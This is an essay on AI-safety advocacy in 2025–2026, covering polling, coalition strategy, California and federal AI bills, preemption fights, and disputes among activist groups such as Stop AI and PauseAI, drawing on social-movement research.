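A person who agrees that the government should regulate AI may still base their vote on rents, immigration or the price of food. Pollsters distinguish support for a policy from an issue's salience, which is how much it matters to people compared with other issues. AI policies have had wide support for some time, but AI has had low salience.

Several campaigns have published polls showing public support for limits on AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) sets out demands for keeping people in control of AI, alongside a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters. *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults taken the same month. Campaigners have an interest in such results, but David Shor, a Democratic pollster,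 found similar support in the autumn, after Coxon's resignation. His figures, which Mowshowitz published in thezvi, showed that large majorities in both parties wanted the government to act immediately, even when the question included a reminder about competition from China.

The table compares questions that Americans answered in 2026 with the Gallup figure that Narayanan and Kapoor cited.

| Question | Result | Poll |
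|---|---|---|
| Should superintelligence be prohibited, at least for now? | 69% yes | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March |
| Is AI likely to cause widespread job loss within five to ten years? | 80% very or somewhat likely | Shor, autumn |
| Could AI threaten humanity's survival? | 64% very or somewhat likely | Shor, autumn |
| Should AI development slow down or stop? | Nearly 80% in favour | National poll quoted in thezvi, autumn |
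| How important is AI among 39 issues? | 22nd, about level with crime | Shor, autumn |
| What is the country's most important problem? | About 0.5% name AI or advancing technology | Gallup |

The last two questions both measure salience, but AI is less likely to register in Gallup's because Gallup asked people to name a problem themselves, whereas Shor gave them a list that included AI. Someone might rank AI tenth on a list but not think of it when a pollster asks what is wrong with the country.

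AI's salience was rising quickly in the autumn, and Shor said it had grown as much in one week as in the previous year. Mowshowitz was pleased but doubted that public hostility to AI would look quite so strong after accounting for how little most people think about it. Growth after a week of alarming news may also fade, and it would take another poll in the spring to find out.

It is harder to tell whether people have become more afraid of losing control of AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic survey for the claim that concern fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. But Trippenbach and his colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, wrote in late 2025 that various polls showed concern steady at around 60 per cent. Pollsters can get very different answers by changing the wording, for example from "concerned" to "very concerned", without anyone changing their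 mind.

Politicians have more reason to respond to an issue that decides votes. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a well-known study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that ordinary people's opinions had almost no independent influence. The essay argues that money shapes policy when few people are watching, but that voters can win when an issue reaches elections. It acknowledges gun control as an exception, since years of pressure after the Parkland school shooting produced no federal gun control law. Public attention may therefore be necessary for some laws, but it does not guarantee them.

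### One demand or a package

Campaigners with several popular demands can't assume that a package of them would be popular too. In the poll for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 73 per cent wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72 per cent wanted AI companies to be legally responsible for harms, and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited for the time being. These figures don't show how many people wanted all three.

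At most 69 per cent of voters wanted the whole package, because no more than that wanted the prohibition. The lowest possible figure is 14 per cent. The shares who rejected or were unsure about each demand were 27, 28 and 31 per cent, which would add up to 86 per cent of voters if they were all different people. The real figure is probably much closer to 69, since people who want one restriction on AI companies often want another. Some voters would also accept a package for one demand they cared about, and others would reject it because of one they hated.

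In the July focus groups, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe: federal safety tests, compulsory incident reports, a way to switch AI off in a crisis, tighter controls on chip exports, freedom for states to pass their own laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". These results are encouraging for anyone drafting a joint bill, but they do not show whether adding a seventh policy would gain or lose votes.

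An experiment on climate policy came closer to testing that. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) showed 2,476 Americans policy packages whose contents varied at random. Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee increased support for a climate package. Results for each party are more useful to a campaigner than the average gain, because a measure that is very popular with Democrats can raise the average even if it reduces support among Republicans.

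The finding partly supports the idea that people will accept a policy they care little about if it comes with one they want. A bill that controlled dangerous models might become more popular if it also let parents sue over harmful chatbots. However, housing and higher wages are benefits, while most AI proposals are restrictions, and each new restriction may give another industry a reason to fight the bill. Climate change had also divided the parties for years before the experiment. AI had not divided them nearly as much by the autumn of 2026, so adding a minimum wage to an AI bill might create a partisan quarrel.

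### What campaigners can take from this

Advocates of a broad movement have good reason to talk about jobs, children and data centres, because those subjects reach people whom talk of extinction does not. There is also no sign that worrying about one danger makes people care less about another. It is more doubtful that laws on familiar harms will also help with more advanced systems, as advocates hope. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* calls this "the least proven claim here". It is also unclear whether the new recruits would back stronger measures. To find out, researchers would need to follow people who joined because of a data centre and see whether they supported a pause in training the largest models a year later.

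People who want a narrow message can reply that these tests measured the wrong thing. They want decision-makers to understand the danger, and don't expect a sentence about extinction to be the most persuasive message on a leaflet. ControlAI, a campaign group, used a team of three to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, with a case centred on catastrophe. The focus groups also suggest that ordinary people can take loss of control seriously if they hear about Hugging Face. Advocates of a narrow message could stop appealing to famous executives and still talk about the same risks. They would still have a problem if they needed a mass movement, because extinction came last in both large tests.

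The results only partly support critics of extinction talk. These critics can no longer easily claim that frightening headlines make readers indifferent to discrimination. They can say that present harms move people more, but if extinction warnings move the public so little, it is harder to blame those warnings for taking over public debate. If the warnings do distract people, those people would have to be mainly ministers, editors and donors, whom none of these experiments studied. The success of environmental messages also does not necessarily help a campaign about biased hiring software, which people who aren't looking for a job may find almost as remote as extinction.

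Groups that cooperate without a shared framing could use different messages with different audiences. A security group might talk to Trump voters about weapons while a union talked to its members about jobs, and both could ask for the same incident reports. Because each audience could hear what the other was told, the messages could differ in emphasis but not contradict each other. In the focus groups, some conservative men feared that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. This creates an unexpected chance to cooperate with people who fear extinction, many of whom also want such an agreement, although the two groups might disagree about how far to trust China to keep it.

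## Whether broad coalitions have won or lost laws

Broad coalitions have stopped American AI bills more often than they have passed them. In each of the five campaigns in the table, the allies had different reasons for taking part. Stopping a bill is usually easier than passing one, so these results alone do not show whether breadth helps.

| Campaign | Who joined | Shared demand | Main disagreement | Result by early December 2026 |
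|---|---|---|---|---|
| For California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety groups, actors, a women's organisation, AI researchers | Safety duties for developers of the largest models | Which harms mattered most to them | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it |
| For California's SB 53, 2025 | Safety groups, an economic justice group, Anthropic | Published safety plans and incident reports | How much more to ask for | Law |
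| Against the federal moratorium, 2025 | State officials, unions, child safety groups, musicians, safety groups, the populist right | Remove the moratorium | Nearly everything else about AI | Senate removed it |
| Superintelligence Statement, 2025 | Scientists, conservative broadcasters, former Democratic officials, celebrities | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | How to enforce a ban, and what to do about China | No law |
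| Against the draft Great American AI Act, 2026 | Unions, consumer groups, state legislators, some safety groups | Keep state powers over AI | Whether any federal override is acceptable | Sponsors rewrote it, no law |

### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down. California's attorney general could have sued a company whose model helped cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill did not address biased hiring software or lost jobs.

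The bill was narrow but had fairly broad support. Its three sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement; Encode, the youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power. Hinton and Bengio endorsed the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. More than 120 actors, directors and other entertainers wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill would protect everybody, not just artists.

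OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed California's SB 1047, along with several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

AI ethics researchers had no common position on the bill, and the best-known versions of their usual complaint came from other people. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, wrote that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and job losses. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that it did not address bias or deepfakes. Adding those subjects would probably not have won either of them over, since both also feared the bill would harm open research. A separate bill on discrimination by automated systems failed in the same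 session for reasons unrelated to talk of extinction.

Both houses passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The bill was about AI safety in the narrow sense, and he used an argument for the broad sense to reject it, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost when a small model used for critical decisions might be just as dangerous.

Twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA wanted, which protect performers from unauthorised digital copies. The union had not abandoned SB 1047, but Newsom could veto it and still point to the laws he had signed for the actors, while the safety groups had no second bill.

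Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Its sponsors were Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored the vetoed bill, and the Secure AI Project. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Wiener had dropped the earlier bill's requirements that developers undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and the campaign attracted far fewer celebrities than the one for the earlier bill.

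SB 53 also selects models by size, so Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 cannot fully explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. SB 53 cost companies much less, and it followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had appointed after the veto and that Li helped lead. Two weeks after signing SB 53, he vetoed a union bill that would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. His decisions therefore seem to have depended more on what a bill would cost businesses than on which AI harm it addressed.

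The two bills were so different that their outcomes are not good evidence for either a broad or a narrow movement. Advocates of a broad movement can point out that the legislature passed the stronger bill when actors and women's groups were asking for it, and those who prefer a narrow one can reply that the campaign with fewer famous allies produced the law.

### The moratorium

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the budget bill. Its supporters argued that companies could not follow 50 sets of rules. The groups that opposed it wanted the Senate to remove it, but almost every one had a different reason.

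- State officials defended their right to legislate. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, and so did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas.
- Child safety groups feared losing state laws on chatbots and on sexual images of children.
- Musicians and songwriters wanted to keep a Tennessee law of 2024 that stops people from copying a singer's voice with AI. Blackburn is a senator for Tennessee.
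- Unions and civil rights groups relied on states to regulate automated hiring and surveillance at work.
- Safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) hoped that California and New York would regulate the most capable models, since Congress had not.
- Bannon and other populists on the right did not want to do technology companies a favour.

Amodei also opposed the moratorium. He said ten years was too long and asked for a federal transparency rule instead, a milder position than most of his allies took.

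The opponents needed 51 votes to remove the clause. The Senate had 47 Democrats and allied independents, so if all of them voted to remove it, the opponents would need only four Republicans.

Supporters of the moratorium tried to divide its opponents. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas agreed with Blackburn to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and the copying of people's voices and faces. That would have satisfied two of the groups and left the others to fight alone. But Blackburn's allies told her that the exemptions were too weak, and she withdrew from the deal about a day later. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole clause.

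The final 99 to 1 vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once he had lost. A vote held two days earlier, while Blackburn was still negotiating, would probably have been close.

Leicht gives most of the credit to popular opposition, which reached senators through Bannon and Blackburn, and considers PauseAI's contribution very small by comparison. His account is consistent with the vote count, because the votes in doubt were Republican. It also suggests that safety groups benefited from an alliance they did not lead.

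They had to keep defending what they had won. Republicans tried to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband money to states with laws the administration considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination with a weaker one in May 2026, after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group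 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The vote also hid a disagreement among the moratorium's opponents about preemption, the use of federal law to override or block state laws. Some disliked preemption in any form, while others objected only because Congress was offering nothing in return. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, was in the second group. In a May 2025 committee speech, she agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for innovation, business and consumers, but thought a freeze would give Congress another reason not to act (Trahan, 2025). A year later she was writing her own preemption bill.

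### The Superintelligence Statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Others came from both sides of American politics, including Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed, and more than 100,000 other people eventually added their names. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the extinction statement two years earlier, did not sign this one.

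The companies' absence suggests that the demand would have constrained them, since an executive who signed would have been asking the government to forbid his own plans. In that respect the Superintelligence Statement was narrower than the extinction statement, but it attracted a politically wider group.

Signing the text was still much less demanding than agreeing on a bill. Nobody had to decide which computers inspectors could access, who would judge whether scientists agreed, or what to do if China refused to take part. Bannon and an advocate of international treaties could both sign because the text did not mention the obligations of the United States or China. Rice and Beck did not have to vote for a budget or justify prison sentences.

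The best-known attempt to turn the demand into law is the bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026. How much the statement influenced them is unclear, since Casar credits a book for his concern. Sanders also wants a permanent ban, whereas the statement's signatories would lift theirs under two conditions, so a supporter of the statement could reasonably vote against a permanent ban.

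In November 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed bans on superintelligence among the ideas with emerging support in both parties. That was a considerable change from 2023, when few politicians would discuss the subject. But no legislature had enacted a ban, and the paper did not attribute the change to the statement. The statement may have made the demand for a ban respectable, particularly on the right, where a politician could point to Bannon and Beck. Testing that would require asking legislators what had influenced them.

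### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, developers of frontier AI (the most capable models) would accept federal safety rules in exchange for states losing some of their power to write their own.

The safety rules would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if anyone was in imminent danger. Licensed auditors would check them every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). California's SB 53 requires no such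 audits, so people who fear catastrophe stood to gain from the draft.

In return, for three years states could not regulate how companies develop AI models. They could still enforce general laws on civil rights, labour and privacy, and regulate how people use AI. State attorneys general would also help to enforce the federal rules. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

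Some of the state laws at risk did not concern catastrophic risks. Trahan's office expected the draft to override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another that requires watermarks on AI content. Gebru and her co-authors had asked for training-data disclosure in 2023 and praised watermarking.

The draft therefore seemed likely to split the alliance that had defeated the moratorium. Safety groups could accept losing the state laws in exchange for audits of the largest developers, but unions, artists and consumer groups would lose protection and get little from rules about catastrophes.

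In June, MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quoted a union federation and an AI safety group that both objected to the draft. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions, would not accept any attempt to stop states from keeping workers safe. Brad Carson, president of the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said that states had protected families from technology companies while Congress stalled, and called the override "a generational mistake".

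Two consumer groups, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge, also criticised the draft. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, noted that trade associations for software and technology companies supported it. Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not even serve as a basis for discussion. In a letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to strike down state laws.

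Some objections did concern catastrophe. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. So groups that feared catastrophe could reject the draft for their own reasons as well as out of loyalty to their allies.

### Loyalty and its price

Leicht thinks the loyalty mattered a great deal. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that focused on preemption and did not mention the safety rules. The advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with pictures of a candlelit vigil for dead children.

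He believes the safety groups expected a better bargain later, as public concern grew, and had also committed themselves to the alliance against the moratorium. In his view, most of that alliance, including unions, child safety groups and populists, would never trade state laws for rules about catastrophes, so the safety groups could use it to stop bills but not to make a deal.

Leicht says he liked the draft, and he admits it would probably have failed anyway. He worries more about politicians who care about catastrophe but disagree with the alliance on copyright, privacy or jobs. If they see what happened to Trahan, they may decide not to propose anything.

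The charge is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one side. ARI may have chosen images of dead children because voters respond more to danger to children than to audits. And if ARI thought a better deal would come, opposing the draft was a reasonable way to get one.

The clearest disagreement in June was among people who gave priority to catastrophic risks, over how much to concede for a law against them. Leicht wanted safety groups to take the draft seriously, and ARI wanted to defeat it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, was between them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. He wanted Congress to fix it.

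### The second draft

Trahan and Obernolte then divided their draft. Eleven bills on research, education and other subjects cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan and Obernolte put the frontier safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

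Its safety powers were in some ways stronger. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Its preemption was much narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, states could not place new obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. They could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate the people who use AI.

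Trahan's office named three frontier safety laws as the main targets: SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The people who feared catastrophe would now be giving up their own state laws in exchange for a federal one, rather than those of artists or consumer groups.

Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because the override reached too far, but it changed sides and called the bill the best proposal so far for frontier AI, according to *ICYMI* from Lori Trahan's office. This counts against Leicht's view that groups outside AI safety would never agree to such an exchange, since at least one was willing to once the sponsors had removed the clauses that hurt it.

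Encode, Bullock and Leicht also praised the revision in *What They're Saying*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office. The office had reason to quote supporters, though several of them asked for further changes. None of the nine organisations quoted was a union. The timing probably also helped, because OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face two days before the bill appeared.

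ARI was still not satisfied, and its objections concerned catastrophe as much as other harms. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that states would lose their powers immediately, while the new system of private auditors would take years to set up. In the meantime, a dangerous model might face less oversight than before. He also objected that the override had no end date, that courts might apply it to ordinary safety laws for patients and consumers, and that employees would have no way to report violations.

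The dispute between groups concerned with catastrophe and groups that rely on state laws was therefore narrower than it first looked. It depended on the wording of one clause, so the sponsors could reduce it by rewriting that clause. Groups that oppose all preemption on principle, as the AFL-CIO's June statement implies it does, would still object.

### After the midterm elections

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of another version of the bill. It would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. It would also extend incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

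A federal floor removes most of the reason for safety groups and consumer groups to disagree. California could keep SB 53 wherever it was stricter than the federal law. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their leadership in November, also opposes a federal ceiling and is writing a bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

But a floor also removes most of what the industry wanted. A company that accepts federal audits so that it can follow one set of rules gains little if New York can still add a second set. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association of technology companies, told a conference on 1 December that the real question was whether the country would have a harmonised approach. It also reports that Alan Butler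 of EPIC wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. The sponsors can satisfy one of them fairly easily, but satisfying both would require federal rules so strong that states had no wish to add to them.

Dividing the subject between federal and state governments may be a compromise. On 22 November, governors of both parties asked Washington to handle national and international risks and leave states to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Campaigners against catastrophe and campaigners against present harms could then each work mainly with the government that handled their subject, without agreeing on which came first. This would be difficult for events that belong to both subjects, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers.

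By 2 December Trahan had not released the text of her new version, and the July bill had not reached a vote in the House. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take office in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Why stopping a bill is easier

Blocking a bill takes less agreement than passing one, because opponents only have to agree that it is worse than the present situation. In 2025 a musician in Nashville and a researcher in Berkeley could both see what they would lose under the moratorium, without knowing what the other wanted instead. Supporters of a bill have to agree on its clauses and then win in a committee, in both houses and with a governor or president, while opponents need to win at only one of these stages.

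Passing a bill will be harder than blocking the moratorium was. In 2025 opponents of the moratorium needed the 47 senators on the Democratic side and four Republicans. In January 2027 the Democrats will have 56 seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority prevent a vote. They will again need four Republicans if their own side holds together, but all 60 senators will have to support the same text, the House will have to pass it, and Trump will have to sign it. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and two-thirds of the House.

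A coalition that failed to pass a law may have been no weaker than one that stopped a bill. The defeat of the moratorium is good evidence that people with very different worries can act together for a few weeks when each has something to lose, but it gives little evidence about whether they could write a law.

Other causes could explain each result. Newsom chose whether to sign each California bill, and a different governor might have signed the first. The moratorium's supporters had put it in a budget bill that Republicans badly wanted to finish, so dropping it was an easy way to remove an obstacle. If its sponsors had filed the June draft as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, which would have slowed it no matter who supported it.

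A Utah bill shows how much one powerful opponent can matter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, combined the two kinds of risk in HB 286. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan for their models and, if children were likely to use their chatbots, a child protection plan. The bill cleared a House committee with no votes against it. The White House then wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's breadth does not seem to have put off legislators, but it did not save the bill when a president of their own party opposed it. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June, with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and plans to bring the bill back.

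Broad laws can also pass. Connecticut enacted a wide-ranging AI law in 2026, although Schruers's association had asked the governor to veto it. But a law that covers many subjects doesn't necessarily have a broad coalition behind it.

Five campaigns are too few to estimate how much breadth adds to a bill's chances. They are also not independent, since Encode took part in most of them and SB 53 was a revision of SB 1047. People remember these campaigns because they were dramatic, so they may not be typical of state AI bills. Broadband Breakfast reports an industry count of 1,134 bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. A researcher could record who supported each bill, what it required and which party controlled the state, then compare bills of similar strength. Until someone does this, the five cases support only modest conclusions. Breadth did not prevent SB 1047 from passing both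 houses, and it helped to stop the moratorium. By December 2026, none of the five campaigns had produced a law that lets a government halt the development of a dangerous model.

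## Why campaigners split, and how opponents use it

The most bitter splits among AI campaigners have been between people who fear much the same thing. They have quarrelled over whether to break the law and whether to work with AI companies, and a narrower message would not have settled either question. But in other movements, people have left because the agenda grew. Opponents of AI regulation have used both the quarrels and the alliances.

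### Stop AI and PauseAI

Stop AI grew out of the social media hashtag "No AGI" in 2024. PauseAI says the founders set it up because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. That is one side's account, but it fits Stop AI's later protests. In February 2025, police arrested three of its protesters, including co-founder Guido Reichstadter, after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

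The two groups' demands also differ, since PauseAI asks for a temporary pause. But people who disagree about how long a pause should last can probably share an organisation more easily than people who disagree about whether to risk arrest, because if some members break the law, the others may have to answer for it.

Stop AI has also attacked other people who warn about AI. One of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called Neil Buddy Shah a murderer. Shah chairs a trust that helps govern Anthropic. Two months later, a protester shouted during an event with Bengio. The group has criticised Yudkowsky on social media too, although he wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

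Émile Torres, by contrast, is one of Stop AI's best-known supporters and a prominent critic of the AI safety movement who has called effective altruism "sort of a cult". Torres appeared on the first episode of Stop AI's podcast and posted a photograph in its T-shirt. If campaigners chose their allies by which risk they put first, Stop AI would have been closer to Yudkowsky than to Torres.

In November 2025 OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices because of threats from someone linked to Stop AI. Stop AI said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Stop AI and Torres both denounced him, and the group said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI US said it had never worked with Stop AI, but PauseAI had organised a protest with the same man in 2024, which anyone who wanted to connect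 the two groups could cite.

### Working with the companies

The dispute over how to treat AI companies involves many more people. Hubinger and Coxon, for instance, broadly agree about the danger, but Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger stayed. Someone who stays can argue that other firms will build advanced AI anyway, and that researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how to make them safe. Anthropic has also supported some regulation, including SB 53. Critics reply that a company with a conscientious reputation recruits more easily, and that each new model pushes its rivals to go faster.

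Some of the doubts come from inside the field. A survey in about 2024 asked 17 AI safety experts what mistakes their community was making, and Transformer quoted two of the answers. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, said it was as if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when acting on those motives looks so much like seeking power.

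ControlAI, which lobbied British parliamentarians about extinction, also objects to the field's funding. It devotes more than 500 words of its published strategy explanation to criticising Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety work. ControlAI grew out of Conjecture, an AI start-up. Transformer, which reported the criticism, disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder too.

A broader movement would probably make this quarrel worse. Many union members, artists and AI ethicists blame the companies, so their joining would strengthen the campaigners who want nothing to do with Anthropic, and it could decide who wins the dispute. Those campaigners might find a union organiser an easier ally than Hubinger, even though Hubinger shares their fear of extinction.

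### Disputes in the nuclear disarmament movement

Robert Benford, a sociologist who helped develop the idea of framing, studied such disputes among nuclear disarmament groups in Austin, Texas. In a 1993 paper he distinguished three types, and AI campaigners have had all three.

- Diagnostic disputes are about the problem or its causes. Some Austin groups blamed underlying causes of the arms race, such as the power of the weapons industry, while others blamed particular policies and politicians, according to a textbook chapter, *The Role of Ideas*. McCoy, of Humans First, similarly blames investors and executives who answer to nobody. Soares thinks that nobody knows how to control a superhuman system, in which case better-behaved executives would not solve the problem.
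- Prognostic disputes are about the remedy or how to achieve it. ARI and Leicht had one over the Great American AI Act. The quarrels over illegal protest and over Anthropic also belong here.
- Frame resonance disputes are about presentation. Sherman wants to start with children and data centres, while advocates of a narrow message want to start with loss of control.

AI campaigners have quarrelled most angrily about remedies and tactics, perhaps partly because people who disagree about which risks matter rarely join the same group. An AI ethicist who considers superintelligence a fantasy would not have joined PauseAI, so she could not leave it in protest. These disagreements can keep people apart for years without causing a visible split.

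Benford found disputes throughout the Austin movement and thought they did both harm and good. *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019) explains that disputes used up some groups' resources and stopped them from mobilising, but stirred others into action. Disputes could split people or bring them closer together. They could also lead groups to divide up the work of persuasion, with each developing its own account of the movement's strategy and identity.

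Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* reports Benford's finding that the most radical and most moderate groups had the most trouble, both among their own members and with other groups. They eventually fell apart when they could not resolve their differences. Stop AI's crisis in November 2025 fits this pattern, though one case is little evidence for a general rule.

In a well-known 1975 study of 53 protest groups, the sociologist William Gamson found that those that split were more likely to fail. But as Ghaziani and Kretschmer point out, he counted only formal splits as conflict, so the study cannot show whether ordinary arguments do any damage. It is also uncertain whether splitting causes failure, since members may leave a group because it is already failing.

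Groups often split when things are going well, too. Kretschmer observes that people who disagree have less reason to stay together when there are enough money and recruits to support two organisations. Victories can also cause splits, because members who agreed on ending a war may find that they agree on little else once it is over. If AI groups multiply after the surge of attention in autumn 2026, that will not necessarily mean the movement is in decline.

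### When the agenda grows

Broad agendas do cause some splits. The National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, lost members over two issues in its early years. A group of conservative members from Ohio left when it decided to support abortion rights, and later formed an organisation for women who wanted to avoid such subjects. Many members with ties to trade unions left when it supported the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of equality between the sexes, because it would have overridden laws that protected women at work. PauseAI might lose members in the same way if it took a position on copyright or immigration.

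Membership rules also affect whether groups split. In the 1960s the sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued that organisations are less likely to split if they ask little of their members and let them belong to other groups. Organisations that demand strict agreement produce more factions, because a member who comes to disagree about one thing has to leave. On this view, keeping a movement narrow and its doctrine strict doesn't protect it from splits, and might cause more of them.

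Nuclear disarmament campaigners had much the same argument about breadth that AI campaigners are having now. In 1981 a coalition began planning demonstrations for a United Nations meeting on the arms race the following June. One side wanted to demand only a freeze on nuclear weapons, because a single goal would be easier to achieve. The other wanted to show how nuclear technology was connected to many other injustices. The leaders fought so hard that they put the event at risk, but the demonstrations were enormous.

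Patrick Lacefield, who was active in several of the coalition's member groups, still thought it had taken on too many issues. In his view, a coalition could include groups that disagreed about Cuba, abortion and military spending, but it could not campaign effectively on all those issues. An AI coalition could likewise admit people with any reason for concern while asking for only one or two laws.

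A referendum in California supports Lacefield's advice. Its organisers first proposed a freeze on nuclear weapons, with the money saved to be spent on "human needs". When polls suggested that this would fail, they removed the spending part, and voters approved the rest. This is direct evidence that an added cause can lose votes, although it comes from one state and one question. In the climate experiment by Bergquist and her colleagues, however, adding social policies to a package increased support for it, so campaigners evidently need to test each combination.

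### Whether radicals help moderates

Even when a movement splits, its most extreme groups may increase support for its moderate ones, though they may also reduce it. Either result is called a radical flank effect. For example, Stop AI might make PauseAI look reasonable, or it might make everyone who worries about AI look dangerous.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments. The first, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants, and the second, on climate change, had 1,656. Everyone read about two invented groups in the same movement. The description of the second group, which was moderate, was always the same, but the first group varied in two ways:

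- Its tactics were either peaceful, such as marches and teach-ins, or radical. The radical climate group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.
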